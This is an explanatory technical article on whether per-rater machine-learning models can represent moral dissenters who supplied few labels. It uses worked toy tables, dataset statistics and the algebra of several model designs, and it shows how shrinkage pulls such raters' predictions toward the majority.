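# Can models of individual raters represent moral dissenters who labeled only a few items?

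## What is a per-rater model, and why do dissenters leave so few labels?

Many machine-learning systems learn to classify text from examples that people have labeled. Researchers show short texts to volunteers or paid workers, called raters (many papers say "annotators"), and ask, for instance, whether a tweet is offensive or whether the narrator of a story behaved badly. Usually several raters see each item, and on moral questions they often disagree. Researchers commonly take the answer most raters gave, called the majority label, and train the model on that label alone.

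Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, their survey of research on disagreement among raters, that voting can hide the perspectives of people who are outnumbered. One response is a per-rater model, which takes an item and a rater's identity and predicts the label that rater would give. The hope is that the model will represent someone's unusual moral views instead of averaging them with everyone else's. Whether that works depends a great deal on how many of that person's labels the model was trained on, and there are usually very few.

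### A small table, worked by hand

Suppose five people judge four acts. Ruth, Omar, Lena and Paul think a kind lie is fine, but Ines thinks lying is wrong even when it is kind. The table shows how each person would judge the acts after some thought. Parentheses mark judgments that nobody collected, so they are missing from the model's data.

| Act | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Paul | Ines | Majority label |
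|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a dying man that his sons have made peace, when they have not | fine | fine | fine | (fine) | (wrong) | fine |
| Praising a friend's bad novel | fine | fine | (fine) | (fine) | wrong | fine |
| Keeping the cash from a lost wallet | wrong | wrong | (wrong) | (wrong) | wrong | wrong |
| Telling a child that the dead dog went to live on a farm | fine | fine | (fine) | fine | (wrong) | fine |

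If we first count every judgment in the table, including those in parentheses, the other four raters outvote Ines on every question about lying, and majority voting removes her three objections from the training data. A model that reproduces the majority label perfectly then agrees with 17 of the 20 judgments, or 85%. All three of its errors are on Ines's judgments, and it matches her only on the wallet question.

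Her dissent is harder to see with only the twelve collected labels. Ratings of the deathbed lie and the story about the dog look unanimous because the one person who would have objected never rated them. Her only recorded objection, to the flattery, is outvoted two to one.

A "soft label", the proportion of raters who chose each answer, keeps more information than a vote. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a research competition on learning from disagreement, scored its entrants mainly on soft labels. For the bad novel, the soft label is two thirds "fine" and one third "wrong". This shows that someone objected but not who, so it cannot distinguish one person who rejects all lies from a different objector on each item.

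A per-rater model predicts how each rater would label an item. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) writes the data as triples of an item *x<sub>i</sub>*, a rater *a<sub>j</sub>* and the label *y<sub>ij</sub>* that the rater gave the item. An ordinary classifier predicts one aggregated label from *x<sub>i</sub>* alone, whereas a per-rater model predicts *y<sub>ij</sub>* from the pair (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*), including pairs that have no label. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same task as filling in a spreadsheet that has a row for each text, a column for each rater and many blank cells.

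The model has to fill Ines's two blank cells using only her labels on a wallet case, which everyone condemns, and on one piece of flattery, where she dissents. She may reject all lies, in which case both cells should read "wrong". She may only think that writers deserve honest readers, in which case both might read "fine". She may also have clicked the wrong button. Her one dissenting label is consistent with all three explanations.

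In 2025, Abercrombie and colleagues found that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to Xu and Jurgens. So a dissenter is better understood as a rater whose considered judgments often differ from the majority label. A single label that differs from the majority does not make someone a dissenter, and it is weak evidence of what a real dissenter thinks.

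### Three scarcities

Ines is short of data in three separate ways.

She has labeled only a small part of the items, which researchers call label sparsity. Sparsity alone can be harmless. Paul has rated only one act, fewer than Ines, but the majority label would correctly predict all four of his judgments.

Ines has labeled only one item on which she dissents, and more labels from her might not add another. If she went on to judge two hundred cases of theft, she would have far more labels than any other rater in the table, but the model would have no more information about her view of kind lies.

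Ines also has no one in the table who shares her view. If twenty other people had condemned both the flattery and the story about the dog, a model could reasonably guess that Ines, who condemned the flattery, would condemn the story too. Ruth, Omar, Lena and Paul provide no such evidence, and they wouldn't even if all five people had rated every act. A large pool might have the opposite problem, with hundreds of people like Ines who each gave only two labels.

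Some experiments distinguish raters who label few items from raters who often dissent. Mokhberian and colleagues identify the quarter of raters who contributed the fewest labels and, separately, the quarter who agreed least often with the majority. A rater can be in one group without being in the other.

The scarcity of like-minded people is easy to confuse with membership of a small demographic group. Ines may have the same age, sex, race and schooling as Ruth. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, make the distinction explicit: they study minorities "in terms of opinions and response behavior" and leave demographics out. Their measure of dissent needs nothing but the table. For each item a rater labeled, they take the share of the item's other raters who answered differently, and then they average over items. On the collected labels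 Ines scores 1 for the novel and 0 for the wallet, so 0.5 overall. Ruth scores one half for the novel and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.125. (With all twenty judgments in hand Ines would score 0.75, so even the measure of how much she dissents suffers from her missing labels.)

Demographic data are often too patchy to stand in for this. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) searched the writing of some 13,000 Reddit users for phrases that reveal age or gender, and could assign a gender to about 42% of the users and an age group to about 16%. Even complete records would not show what each rater believes. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's views from a group average. Still, belonging to a demographic minority and holding a minority opinion are not independent. The same survey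 cites studies in which political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxic language, so a pool of raters with few members of some group may well lack certain opinions too.

### The real tables

Dissenters leave few labels partly because paying people to label text is expensive. Lowmanstone and colleagues note that dataset creators therefore often give each rater only a small subset of the text. When labels come free from public comments, people choose how much to contribute, and most contribute little. Three datasets recur in research on this problem.

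The largest dataset consists of verdicts on who is at fault in a personal conflict. Welch, Plepi and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Interpersonal Conflict Types and their Impact on Perception Classification*, collected it from a Reddit forum where members describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole), and each commenter counts as a rater. The original collection had 21,000 posts and 364,000 verdicts, which Plepi and colleagues attribute to 104,000 commenters. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, report 327,000 verdicts from 86,000 commenters. Both counts give a mean of under four verdicts per person.

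The typical commenter wrote even fewer verdicts than that mean. In the larger count, 13,000 commenters wrote more than five verdicts each, for a total of 210,000. The other 91,000 people wrote 154,000, or about 1.7 each. Someone in that group who disagreed with the majority on half of all posts would leave, on average, less than one dissenting verdict. Experimenters mostly exclude such people. Sarumi and colleagues, for example, kept only the 2,500 most prolific commenters.

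MD-Agreement is a set of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had 819 American workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk label the tweets as offensive or not, with five workers labeling each tweet. Sarumi and colleagues report a mean of about 66 labels per rater with a standard deviation of 144; Mokhberian and colleagues, who used 9,814 of the tweets, report a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 131. Since every rater gave at least one label, a standard deviation about twice the mean implies that a few raters labeled far more tweets than the rest, and that most labeled fewer than the average.

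Raters in this dataset were unanimous on about 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. About 17% of all labels therefore differed from the majority, which comes to about eleven dissenting labels for the average rater and one or two for a rater with ten labels. Ordinary tweets would probably yield fewer. Leonardelli and colleagues first ran five automatic classifiers over 400,000 tweets, and all five agreed on 92% of them. The researchers then drew equal numbers of tweets with unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two classifier votes, so tweets on which the classifiers disagreed made up two thirds of the sample. Classifier agreement and human agreement correlated moderately (r = 0.51), which suggests that this selection did raise the rate of human disagreement.

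Their quality control, however, could exclude dissenters. Every batch of five tweets contained one on which three expert linguists had agreed. A worker who got that tweet wrong lost their labels for the batch, and anyone below 70% accuracy on such tweets lost all their labels. This is a sensible guard against people who click at random for pay, but a careful worker with an unusual sense of what offends could fail the same test, and the finished table omits anyone who did.

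Social Chemistry is a collection of everyday moral rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write the rules and then rate them. Studies of individual raters often use a subset of 400 rules with 50 ratings each, from a pool of 100 raters. Lowmanstone and colleagues (2026) describe these 400 rules as highly controversial, because an earlier group of five raters had disagreed on them. Half of the possible rater-rule pairs in the subset have a label, an unusually high share for this field.

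| Dataset | Items | Raters | Mean labels per rater | Share of cells filled | Expected holders of a view that 1 person in 100 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit verdicts | 21,000 | 86,000 | about 4 | about 0.02% | 860 |
| MD-Agreement | 10,753 | 819 | 66 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Social Chemistry subset | 400 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 1 |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic, and the final one assumes that the raters resemble the wider population, which they surely do not in every respect. The columns still show a tradeoff between the number of like-minded raters and the number of labels from each. In the Reddit data, many raters would share a rare view, but each gave very few labels. The Social Chemistry subset would have few such raters, with many labels from each. MD-Agreement might have eight like-minded raters, but they would be hard to match with one another. If workers had received tweets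 at random, two raters with 66 labels each would have fewer than 0.5 tweets in common on average.

### What a label reports

A dissenting label is only as informative as the question behind it, and the three datasets ask different questions.

Raters in Social Chemistry answer the question "What portion of people probably agree that…", followed by the rule. The five possible answers are almost no one (under 1%), occasional, controversial, common belief and universally true (over 90%). A label is therefore an estimate of public opinion. Forbes and colleagues give "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example of a controversial rule, and a firm opponent and a firm supporter of abortion could both honestly give it that same label.

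Forbes and colleagues intended workers to express disagreement through the agreement rating, after transcribing the moral judgment in a rule "rather than pick their own". But someone who privately rejects a rule and knows that nearly everyone accepts it must still report near-universal agreement to answer truthfully. Women and city dwellers tended to report higher agreement. That may be because they know different people or because they project their own views onto others, and the ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations. A model that predicts an unusual rater well on this scale has therefore captured an unusual perception of social norms rather than unusual moral views.

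(The names invite confusion here. The Reddit posts came from the Social Chemistry collection, and Sarumi and colleagues call the Reddit verdicts "Social Chemistry" as well. A result under that name may concern either question.)

Raters for MD-Agreement judged whether a tweet was offensive, which is closer to a personal reaction. Sarumi and colleagues class the instructions as mixed because they allowed some subjectivity without explicitly encouraging it. Some of the disagreement is also about meaning. Among the tweets that split raters three to two, Leonardelli and colleagues found rhetorical questions, outbursts aimed at nobody in particular, and remarks that made little sense without the earlier conversation. Two raters with the same values could disagree about any of these.

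The Reddit verdicts come closest to a rater's own moral judgment, since each commenter says whether a particular person was in the wrong. But Welch and colleagues kept only comments with one of the two verdicts, which excludes judgments that both sides were equally to blame, or that neither was. They also caution that the data come from a single English-language forum on a site whose users are not a cross-section of the public. Commenters also post their verdicts publicly, under a username, in a thread where others have already given theirs. Someone who disagrees with the crowd can stay silent, which leaves the same blank cell in the table as never having read the post.

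## How does a model turn a few labels into a picture of one rater?

Suppose Ines labels a third act, skipping a colleague's leaving party, and answers "fine", as most people would. She has already labeled praising the bad novel and keeping the cash from the wallet "wrong". Only her answer about the novel departs from the majority. What would a per-rater model predict for her on the deathbed lie, and what would it base that prediction on?

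Almost every design begins with a text encoder, a language model such as BERT that turns a text into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, often 768. Texts with similar content usually get similar vectors. Mokhberian and colleagues write the vector for a text *x* as *e*(*x*). Designs differ in how they combine *e*(*x*) with information about the rater.

Xu and Jurgens sort more than 110 works on disagreement into three families. Latent-truth models, which go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, assume that every item has one true label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. Task-based models have a separate prediction layer for each rater. Embedding-based models represent each rater as a vector and use the same prediction layer for everyone.

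A latent-truth model would be of little use for predicting Ines's labels. It would probably take the majority label as the truth and count her answer about the novel as a mistake. She labeled two acts that the model would treat as fine, and she called one of them wrong, so a crude estimate gives a 50% chance that she condemns the deathbed lie. It gives the same 50% for any other act that most people accept, whether or not anyone lies in it. The task-based and embedding-based families instead treat her answer as a judgment to predict.

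### A separate output layer for each rater

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, proposed the task-based design that later work most often uses for comparison. (They also tried training a whole model for each rater, and a single layer that outputs every rater's label at once.) All raters share one encoder, and each rater *j* has a final layer with its own weights *w<sub>j</sub>* and constant *b<sub>j</sub>*. For a yes-or-no label, we can write the prediction as

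P(rater *j* says "wrong") = σ(*w<sub>j</sub>* · *e*(*x*) + *b<sub>j</sub>*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability. A score above zero means "wrong" is more likely than not.

Training minimizes a loss summed over all the raters' labels. The loss for one label is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual answer. Blank cells add nothing to the sum, so Ines's layer changes only in response to her three labels, while the encoder changes in response to everyone's.

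A little calculus shows what those three labels can do. Each time plain gradient descent processes one of Ines's labels, it adds a multiple of that text's vector to her weights, with a plus sign if she said "wrong" and a minus sign if she said "fine". If we hold the encoder still, her final weights are

*w* = *w*<sub>start</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*e*(novel) + *c*<sub>2</sub>*e*(wallet) − *c*<sub>3</sub>*e*(party),

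with positive numbers *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>3</sub>. Her score for the deathbed lie is then a leftover from the random starting weights, plus its similarity to the two acts she condemned, minus its similarity to the act she accepted. If the encoder places the deathbed lie close to the flattery, the model leans toward "wrong". If it groups texts by whether they describe a social duty, the party may matter more, and the model leans toward "fine". Her labels can't settle which similarity counts.

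This design can express almost any pattern of judgment, including strictness about lies alone, if the encoder represents lying somehow. But Ines's layer has 769 numbers to set from only three labels. Mokhberian and colleagues describe such layers as under-trained. In their experiments, they made at most 20 passes over the training data, so a rater with three training labels would influence their layer at most 60 times, compared with 20,000 for a rater with a thousand.

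The design comes from work with raters who each labeled many items. Sarumi and colleagues report means of about 2,600 and 4,800 labels per rater in the two collections that Davani and colleagues used, and note that Davani and colleagues left out raters with fewer labels to limit computation. Xu and Jurgens class shared encoders with separate layers as partial pooling, or estimating each person from their own data combined with everyone else's. But the pooling covers only the encoder's representation of texts, and Ines's layer is set from her labels alone.

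*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) offers a variant that pools more, by grouping raters who tend to agree and training one model per group. The prediction for Ines would then draw on the labels of everyone in her group, but her three labels would first have to place her in the right one. She agreed with Ruth and Omar about the wallet and disagreed with them about the novel, so one item supports grouping her with them and one counts against it. If she were placed in their group, the model would predict that she shares their view of kind lies.

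### One vector added to every text

Mokhberian and colleagues wanted to avoid under-trained layers. Their model, AART (Annotator Aware Representations for Texts), has a single output layer for everyone and a rater embedding *f*(*a*) for each rater *a*, of the same length as the text vector. The model adds the two:

*g*(*x*, *a*) = *e*(*x*) + *f*(*a*).

The output layer then computes a label from *g*(*x*, *a*). Training starts each rater embedding at random values and minimizes

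*L* = *L*<sub>CE</sub> + λ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> ‖*f*(*a<sub>j</sub>*)‖ + α Σ<sub>*j*,*j′*</sub> *L<sub>C</sub>*(*j*, *j′*).

*L*<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy on individual labels. The term with λ is a penalty on the length of each rater embedding, which holds raters with few labels close to a common default (the next section explains why that default resembles the majority). The term with α is a contrastive loss, which draws together raters who gave the same label to the same text. For a pair *j* and *j′* who agreed, it is

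*L<sub>C</sub>*(*j*, *j′*) = −log [ exp(−*d*(*j*, *j′*)² / τ) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(−*d*(*j*, *k*)² / τ) ],

where *d* is the distance between two rater embeddings, τ is a constant that Mokhberian and colleagues set to 0.07, and *k* runs over *j′* and all the raters who disagreed with *j*. The loss is small when *j* sits much closer to the person who agreed than to those who did not.

The contrastive term adds information from Ines's co-raters, which separate output layers lack. In MD-Agreement, where five people label each tweet, a rater with three labels has at most twelve co-raters, and some of them may have hundreds of labels. But in Ines's case the information conflicts. The term pulls her embedding toward Ruth's and Omar's because of the wallet and pushes it away from theirs because of the novel.

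The addition itself imposes a stricter limit. Suppose that the output layer is linear, as Mokhberian and colleagues describe the corresponding layer in their baseline. With two labels, it has one set of weights *v* and a constant *b*, and the score for "wrong" is

*v* · (*e*(*x*) + *f*(*a*)) + *b* = [*v* · *e*(*x*) + *b*] + *v* · *f*(*a*) = *s*(*x*) + *t<sub>a</sub>*.

The score is the sum of *s*(*x*), which depends only on the text, and *t<sub>a</sub>*, which depends only on the rater. Although Ines's embedding may contain 768 numbers, it affects her predictions only through *t<sub>a</sub>*, a single number that shifts her score equally on every text. If the shift is positive, her predicted ratings are stricter than average on every text.

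With some made-up scores, we can see what this does to her three labels:

| Act | Shared score *s*(*x*) | Ines's judgment | Prediction with shift 0.5 | Prediction with shift 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising the bad novel | −2 | wrong | fine | wrong |
| Keeping the cash from the wallet | 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Skipping the leaving party | −1 | fine | fine | wrong |
| Deathbed lie (no label) | −2.4 | (wrong) | fine | wrong |

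No single shift can match Ines on both the novel and the party, because the first requires a shift above 2 and the second requires one below 1. With a shift of 2.5, the model gets the deathbed lie right only because it predicts that Ines will condemn nearly everything.

The same algebra applies to any two raters. If the model makes Ines stricter than Ruth about lies, it must make Ines stricter by the same amount about theft and parties, and it can't make Ruth the stricter one on any text. With more than two possible labels, each rater gets one shift per label, but the shifts still don't depend on the topic. The contrastive term doesn't change this, because it acts on the embedding, which affects the prediction only through those shifts. A nonlinear hidden layer between the sum and the output would remove this limit.

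Mokhberian and colleagues also tried appending a rater code (a list of zeros with a single 1 at the rater's position) to the text vector, but it performed worse than addition. When a linear layer follows, this code also adds one fixed shift per rater to the layer's output.

In one experiment, they found that the embeddings encode how closely a rater follows the majority. They added sixteen artificial raters to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who never did, and trained the model on all raters together. When they plotted the embeddings, the two artificial groups were clearly separated, and real raters also spread out according to how often they agreed with the majority. But this doesn't show that the model can predict the labels of someone who always contradicts the majority. That would require reversing the sign of the shared score on every text, which no constant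 shift can do. A shift could still come close if most majority labels were the same, since a contrarian would then nearly always give the other answer.

### Combining the rater and the text earlier

A model can avoid the constant shift by adding the rater's information before the encoder processes the text. The simplest version, which Sarumi and colleagues call the user token, gives each rater a made-up word and appends it to the text. The input becomes [*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w<sub>n</sub>*, *u<sub>j</sub>*], where each *w* is the vector of an ordinary word piece and *u<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's vector. The encoder's layers repeatedly mix information between positions, in amounts that depend on the content of each position, so Ines's token can have a large effect on a text about lying and almost none on a text about a wallet.

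This design's predictions for Ines depend mostly on other raters' labels. Her token starts at random values, and only her three labels adjust it directly. The encoder learns from the whole pool of raters how to use these tokens. If her three labels barely change her token, the model's prediction for her on the deathbed lie will be close to its prediction for an unknown rater, with some noise from the random start.

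Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add two vectors to the input instead of appending a word. Their "annotator embedding" is a learned vector for each rater, like a user token. They multiply it by a weight

α<sub>*a*</sub> = (*W<sub>s</sub>E<sub>s</sub>*) · (*W<sub>a</sub>E<sub>a</sub>*),

where *E<sub>s</sub>* is the average of the text's input vectors, *E<sub>a</sub>* is the rater's vector, and *W<sub>s</sub>* and *W<sub>a</sub>* are matrices that all raters share. They add the weighted vector to the marker that opens the input, whose encoded form the model uses for classification. Since the weight depends on the text, it can be large for lies, zero for theft and even negative for parties. The weight alone would be enough to break the constant shift, and the encoder then allows further interaction.

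Their model learns one vector for each possible label, and a rater's "annotation embedding" is the average of the vectors for the labels they gave in the training data. For Ines, that is two thirds of the "wrong" vector plus one third of the "fine" vector. This requires little data, and it puts her near other raters who condemn two acts in three. But it ignores which acts she condemned. Someone who condemned theft and arson and accepted the party would get the same vector.

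The training procedure creates another problem when a rater has very few labels. When the model trains on one of a rater's labels, Deng and colleagues leave that label out of the average so that the answer doesn't leak into the input. When the model trains on the party, which Ines called "fine", the average includes only "wrong" labels. When it trains on the novel, which she called "wrong", the average is half "wrong" and half "fine". Within her record, a more condemning average goes with the more lenient answer, which is the opposite of what the average should indicate. Leaving out one label hardly changes the average when a rater has hundreds. For a rater with a single training label, like Paul, the training formula divides by zero.

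Newer designs give information about the rater even more influence over the encoder. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 system by Ignatev and colleagues that, instead of storing an embedding for each rater, uses a second network to generate a small set of adjustments to the encoder's weights for that rater, so the encoder can process a text about lying differently for Ines than for Ruth.

### Starting from the texts a rater judged

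Sarumi and colleagues' composite embedding keeps information about the texts behind each label, which Deng and colleagues' average of labels leaves out. They encode every text a rater labeled as a vector, average the vectors separately for positive and negative labels, and join the two averages end to end. The result is the starting value of a special token for that rater, which training then adjusts like a user token.

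For Ines, one half of the composite would be the average of the vectors for the novel and the wallet, and the other half would be the vector for the party. The model can now distinguish her from the person who condemned theft and arson. It could also give a useful starting point for two raters who condemned different lies, since their averages would probably be close even if they labeled no items in common.

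An average of two texts describes a rater imprecisely, though. The midpoint between flattery and theft could represent dishonesty, selfishness, or nothing in particular. The composite also mixes a rater's views with the items the rater happened to receive. Two people with identical views would start with composites that are far apart if one labeled tweets about Covid-19 and the other labeled tweets about an election.

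A rater who gave only one kind of label has no usable composite, because one of the averages has no labels in it. This should be common among people with three labels. About 70% of the Reddit verdicts are "not the asshole", so if verdicts were independent draws with those odds, 37% of commenters with three verdicts would have given the same one each time.

Sarumi and colleagues could also use Reddit commenters' other writing. One method averages the vectors of a person's other posts and comments. Another trains a classifier to guess who wrote a comment, assuming that two people whose comments it confuses are probably similar. Either method could describe a commenter who left only three verdicts, but the description would be based on the person's writing style and topics, and someone who opposes all lies may never have mentioned that view.

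### A few weights on shared patterns

A separate output layer for each rater has too many parameters to estimate from Ines's few labels. If the model instead adds a vector for Ines to the item's representation before a linear layer, the only effect is to shift all her predicted scores by the same amount, so a single number describes her. Low-rank models are between these two, with a handful of parameters per rater.

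The idea comes from recommender systems. Put every rater's scores for every item in a matrix **P**, with a row for each of *N* raters and a column for each of *M* items. A low-rank model assumes that

**P** = **WR**,

where **R** has *B* rows, each a pattern of scores across all items, and **W** holds *B* weights for each rater. *B* is much smaller than *N* or *M*. Every rater is then a mix of the same few patterns, and the model can estimate both matrices from a table with many blank cells.

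*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. The data are choices between two responses to a prompt, and the model predicts that a person prefers response *c* to response *r* with probability σ(reward of *c* − reward of *r*). A fixed table of patterns can't cover new text, so *LoRe* replaces each pattern with a function that scores a text from its vector. Training fits these functions and the raters' weights together. It divides each rater's loss by their number of comparisons, so someone with three choices counts as much toward the shared patterns as someone with three hundred. For a new rater, *LoRe* freezes the patterns and fits only that person's weights.

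The same arithmetic works for moral labels. Suppose that training has produced two patterns, one about harm and one about honesty, and that Ines puts weight *w* on honesty and 1 − *w* on harm:

| Act | Harm pattern | Honesty pattern | Ines's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising the bad novel | −2 | 2 | 4*w* − 2 |
| Keeping the cash from the wallet | 3 | 2 | 3 − *w* |
| Skipping the leaving party | −1 | −2 | −1 − *w* |
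| Deathbed lie | −2.4 | 3 | 5.4*w* − 2.4 |

Any *w* above 0.5 matches all three of her labels and predicts "wrong" for the deathbed lie. One dissenting label is enough for the model to predict her judgment of an unlabeled lie correctly, without also predicting that she objects to parties. Her labels for the wallet and the party add almost no information about *w*, because both patterns give the same answer for those items.

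The same example shows how fragile this is. If we fit *w* by cross-entropy with no penalty, the best value is 1, so the model describes Ines as caring only about honesty. If she had labeled the novel "fine", the best value would be 0, so a single misclick could move her from one end of the scale to the other. Training may also never produce the honesty pattern if few other raters share Ines's view, a problem that a later section covers.

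LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so each rater's reward is a weighted average of the patterns. If every pattern favors one response over another, the model predicts that every possible rater prefers that response. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar model without this restriction. Its weights can be negative, so it can represent a rater who dislikes what a pattern rewards, and even a thorough contrarian, by reversing all the signs.

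With the patterns frozen, fitting a new rater in Barreto and colleagues' model is ordinary logistic regression, so the search can't get stuck on a second-best answer. But three labels are too few to determine the 32 weights that their main version gives each rater. They also warn that with too many patterns the model may in effect become a collection of independent models, one per rater, which brings back the difficulty of separate output layers.

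How the model learned its patterns also matters. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary model on everyone's choices without recording who made them, then refitted its last layer to each new rater using ten examples. The refitted model did about as well as one with no adaptation. Training without rater identities apparently does little to make a model represent the things people disagree about.

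### Reading a rater's labels as examples

All the per-rater designs so far store numbers for each rater and adjust them by training. A model can instead take the rater's past labels as input. In Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, one network converts a person's past choices into a vector, and a second network uses that vector and the text to compute a reward. The model needs no further training for a new rater like Ines, because it has learned from other people which preferences usually accompany a set of choices like her three labels. Since the second network is nonlinear, it can represent her as strict about lies and lenient about parties. In Bose and colleagues' tests, however, the vectors changed little as a new rater supplied more examples.

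A general-purpose language model can do this without special training if a researcher lists Ines's three judgments in the prompt and asks for a fourth. Unlike the other designs here, it can draw on the vast amount of writing it has processed by people who think that lying is always wrong. It could therefore connect the flattery to the deathbed lie even if nobody else in the table shared Ines's view. It could also infer the wrong principle, or predict what a more common type of person would say. Xu and Jurgens caution that simulating raters with language models is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, can amplify stereotypes and tends to understate how much people disagree.

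Barreto and colleagues tested this approach with two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each received ten of a rater's past choices and had to predict another. Both performed at about chance, while the reward-feature model was right about 70% of the time after fitting to ten choices. But the raters were artificial, and each liked or disliked thirteen measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, in a random combination. Knowing how human values fit together doesn't help a language model guess that someone likes adverbs and dislikes long answers, so the test is weak evidence about how well a language model, particularly a current one, would extend a moral view like Ines's from three examples.

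## Why do estimates built on few labels move toward the majority?

Suppose Ines labels three lies told out of kindness and calls each of them wrong, against the majority. A careful guesser would still hedge about her fourth answer. Her three labels could come from a committed opponent of lying or from an ordinary rater who was tired or misread the question, and most pools contain far more ordinary raters. Statisticians call this compromise shrinkage. An individual's estimate moves toward the population average, and it moves further when there is less data on that person. Per-rater models also shrink their estimates, often by an amount nobody chose.

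### The weight on a rater's own labels

Let δ be the difference between a rater's true tendency and the average rater's. We can model each of the rater's *n* labels as a measurement of δ with a random error of variance σ². The average of these measurements, *d*, has an error variance of σ²/*n*. Across raters, δ has mean zero and variance τ². A small τ² means that the raters mostly think alike.

Suppose we estimate δ by multiplying *d* by some number *w* between 0 and 1. This reduces the random error to *w*²σ²/*n*, but it also moves the estimate away from the truth by (1 − *w*)δ. The square of that displacement, averaged over all raters, is (1 − *w*)²τ². The total error,

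*w*²σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²τ²,

is smallest when

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²).

The estimated deviation is therefore *w* times the observed deviation. A rater's own record and the population average count equally when the rater has given σ²/τ² labels. With far fewer labels, *w* is close to 0 and the predictions for that rater are close to those for the average rater.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the same weight from Bayes' rule, assuming that both the errors and the true deviations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Multilevel models extend the idea to groups of people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) fitted such models to the safety judgments of 252 raters.

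The weight pulls an estimate further toward the average when the estimate rests on less data. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, but the standard error of that figure was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced the estimate to 3.5%, and the city dropped to twelfth place. The city in second place was 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. If we ranked raters by their observed rate of disagreement with others, those with few labels would probably crowd the top in the same way.

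### When does the prediction change sides?

The numbers in this example are invented. We measure opinion in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a rater calls a kind lie "fine". The average rater is at +1, a 73% chance of "fine". Ines's true shift from the average is −2, so she is at −1, a 27% chance. The expected prediction for her is 1 − 2*w*.

| Ines's labels on kind lies | Expected score if σ²/τ² = 4 | Expected score if σ²/τ² = 16 |
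|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 8 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 16 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 64 | −0.88 | −0.60 |

With a ratio of 4, the expected prediction reaches zero when Ines has labeled four items and falls on her side of zero only when she has labeled more. With a ratio of 16, she needs more than sixteen labels.

These ratios are plausible for yes-or-no labels. In a logistic model, one label carries about as much information as a reading with error variance 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is never below 4. At that minimum, a ratio of 4 corresponds to raters whose shifts have a standard deviation of 1, and a ratio of 16 to a standard deviation of one half. The approximation is close. With a single label and a ratio of 4, it gives an expected score of 0.60, and solving the logistic model exactly gives 0.62. Ines's labels are therefore equally informative in both columns.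 She needs four times as many in the second because the other raters are more alike, so the model considers a rater like her less likely.

Milder dissenters have to wait longer. If the average rater's score is *m* and the dissenter's shift is larger than *m* in the opposite direction, the expected prediction changes sides when

*n* > (σ²/τ²) × *m* / (|δ| − *m*).

A rater with a shift of −1.5 needs more than eight labels at a ratio of 4. Ines would need more than 36 for a lie that the average rater scores at +1.8, because her own score for it is only −0.2.

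The *n* in these formulas counts only labels that bear on the deviation in question. Ines's judgments of theft add nothing to her *n* for lies, and in a model that gives each rater the same shift on every topic, they make the predictions about lies less accurate. Suppose she has 4 labels on lies, with an average deviation of −2, and 36 on other topics, with an average deviation of 0. Her overall average is −0.2, and since *w* is now 40/44, the model estimates a shift of −0.18. It predicts +0.82 for her on lies, whereas it would have predicted 0 from the four labels on lies alone.

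Most real raters are at the top of the table. The typical Reddit commenter has about 1.7 verdicts, so with a ratio of 4, their own record gets a weight of 0.3, even if all their verdicts concern one topic.

### Shrinkage that nobody wrote down

Few per-rater models contain the formula for *w*. Many contain something close to it, in the form of a penalty on large parameters. Suppose a model represents a rater by a single shift δ and chooses it to minimize

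Σ<sub>*k*</sub>(*y<sub>k</sub>* − δ)² / (2σ²) + λδ²,

where the *y<sub>k</sub>* are the readings from that rater's labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = *nd* / (*n* + 2λσ²). If λ = 1/(2τ²), this is exactly *w* times the observed deviation.

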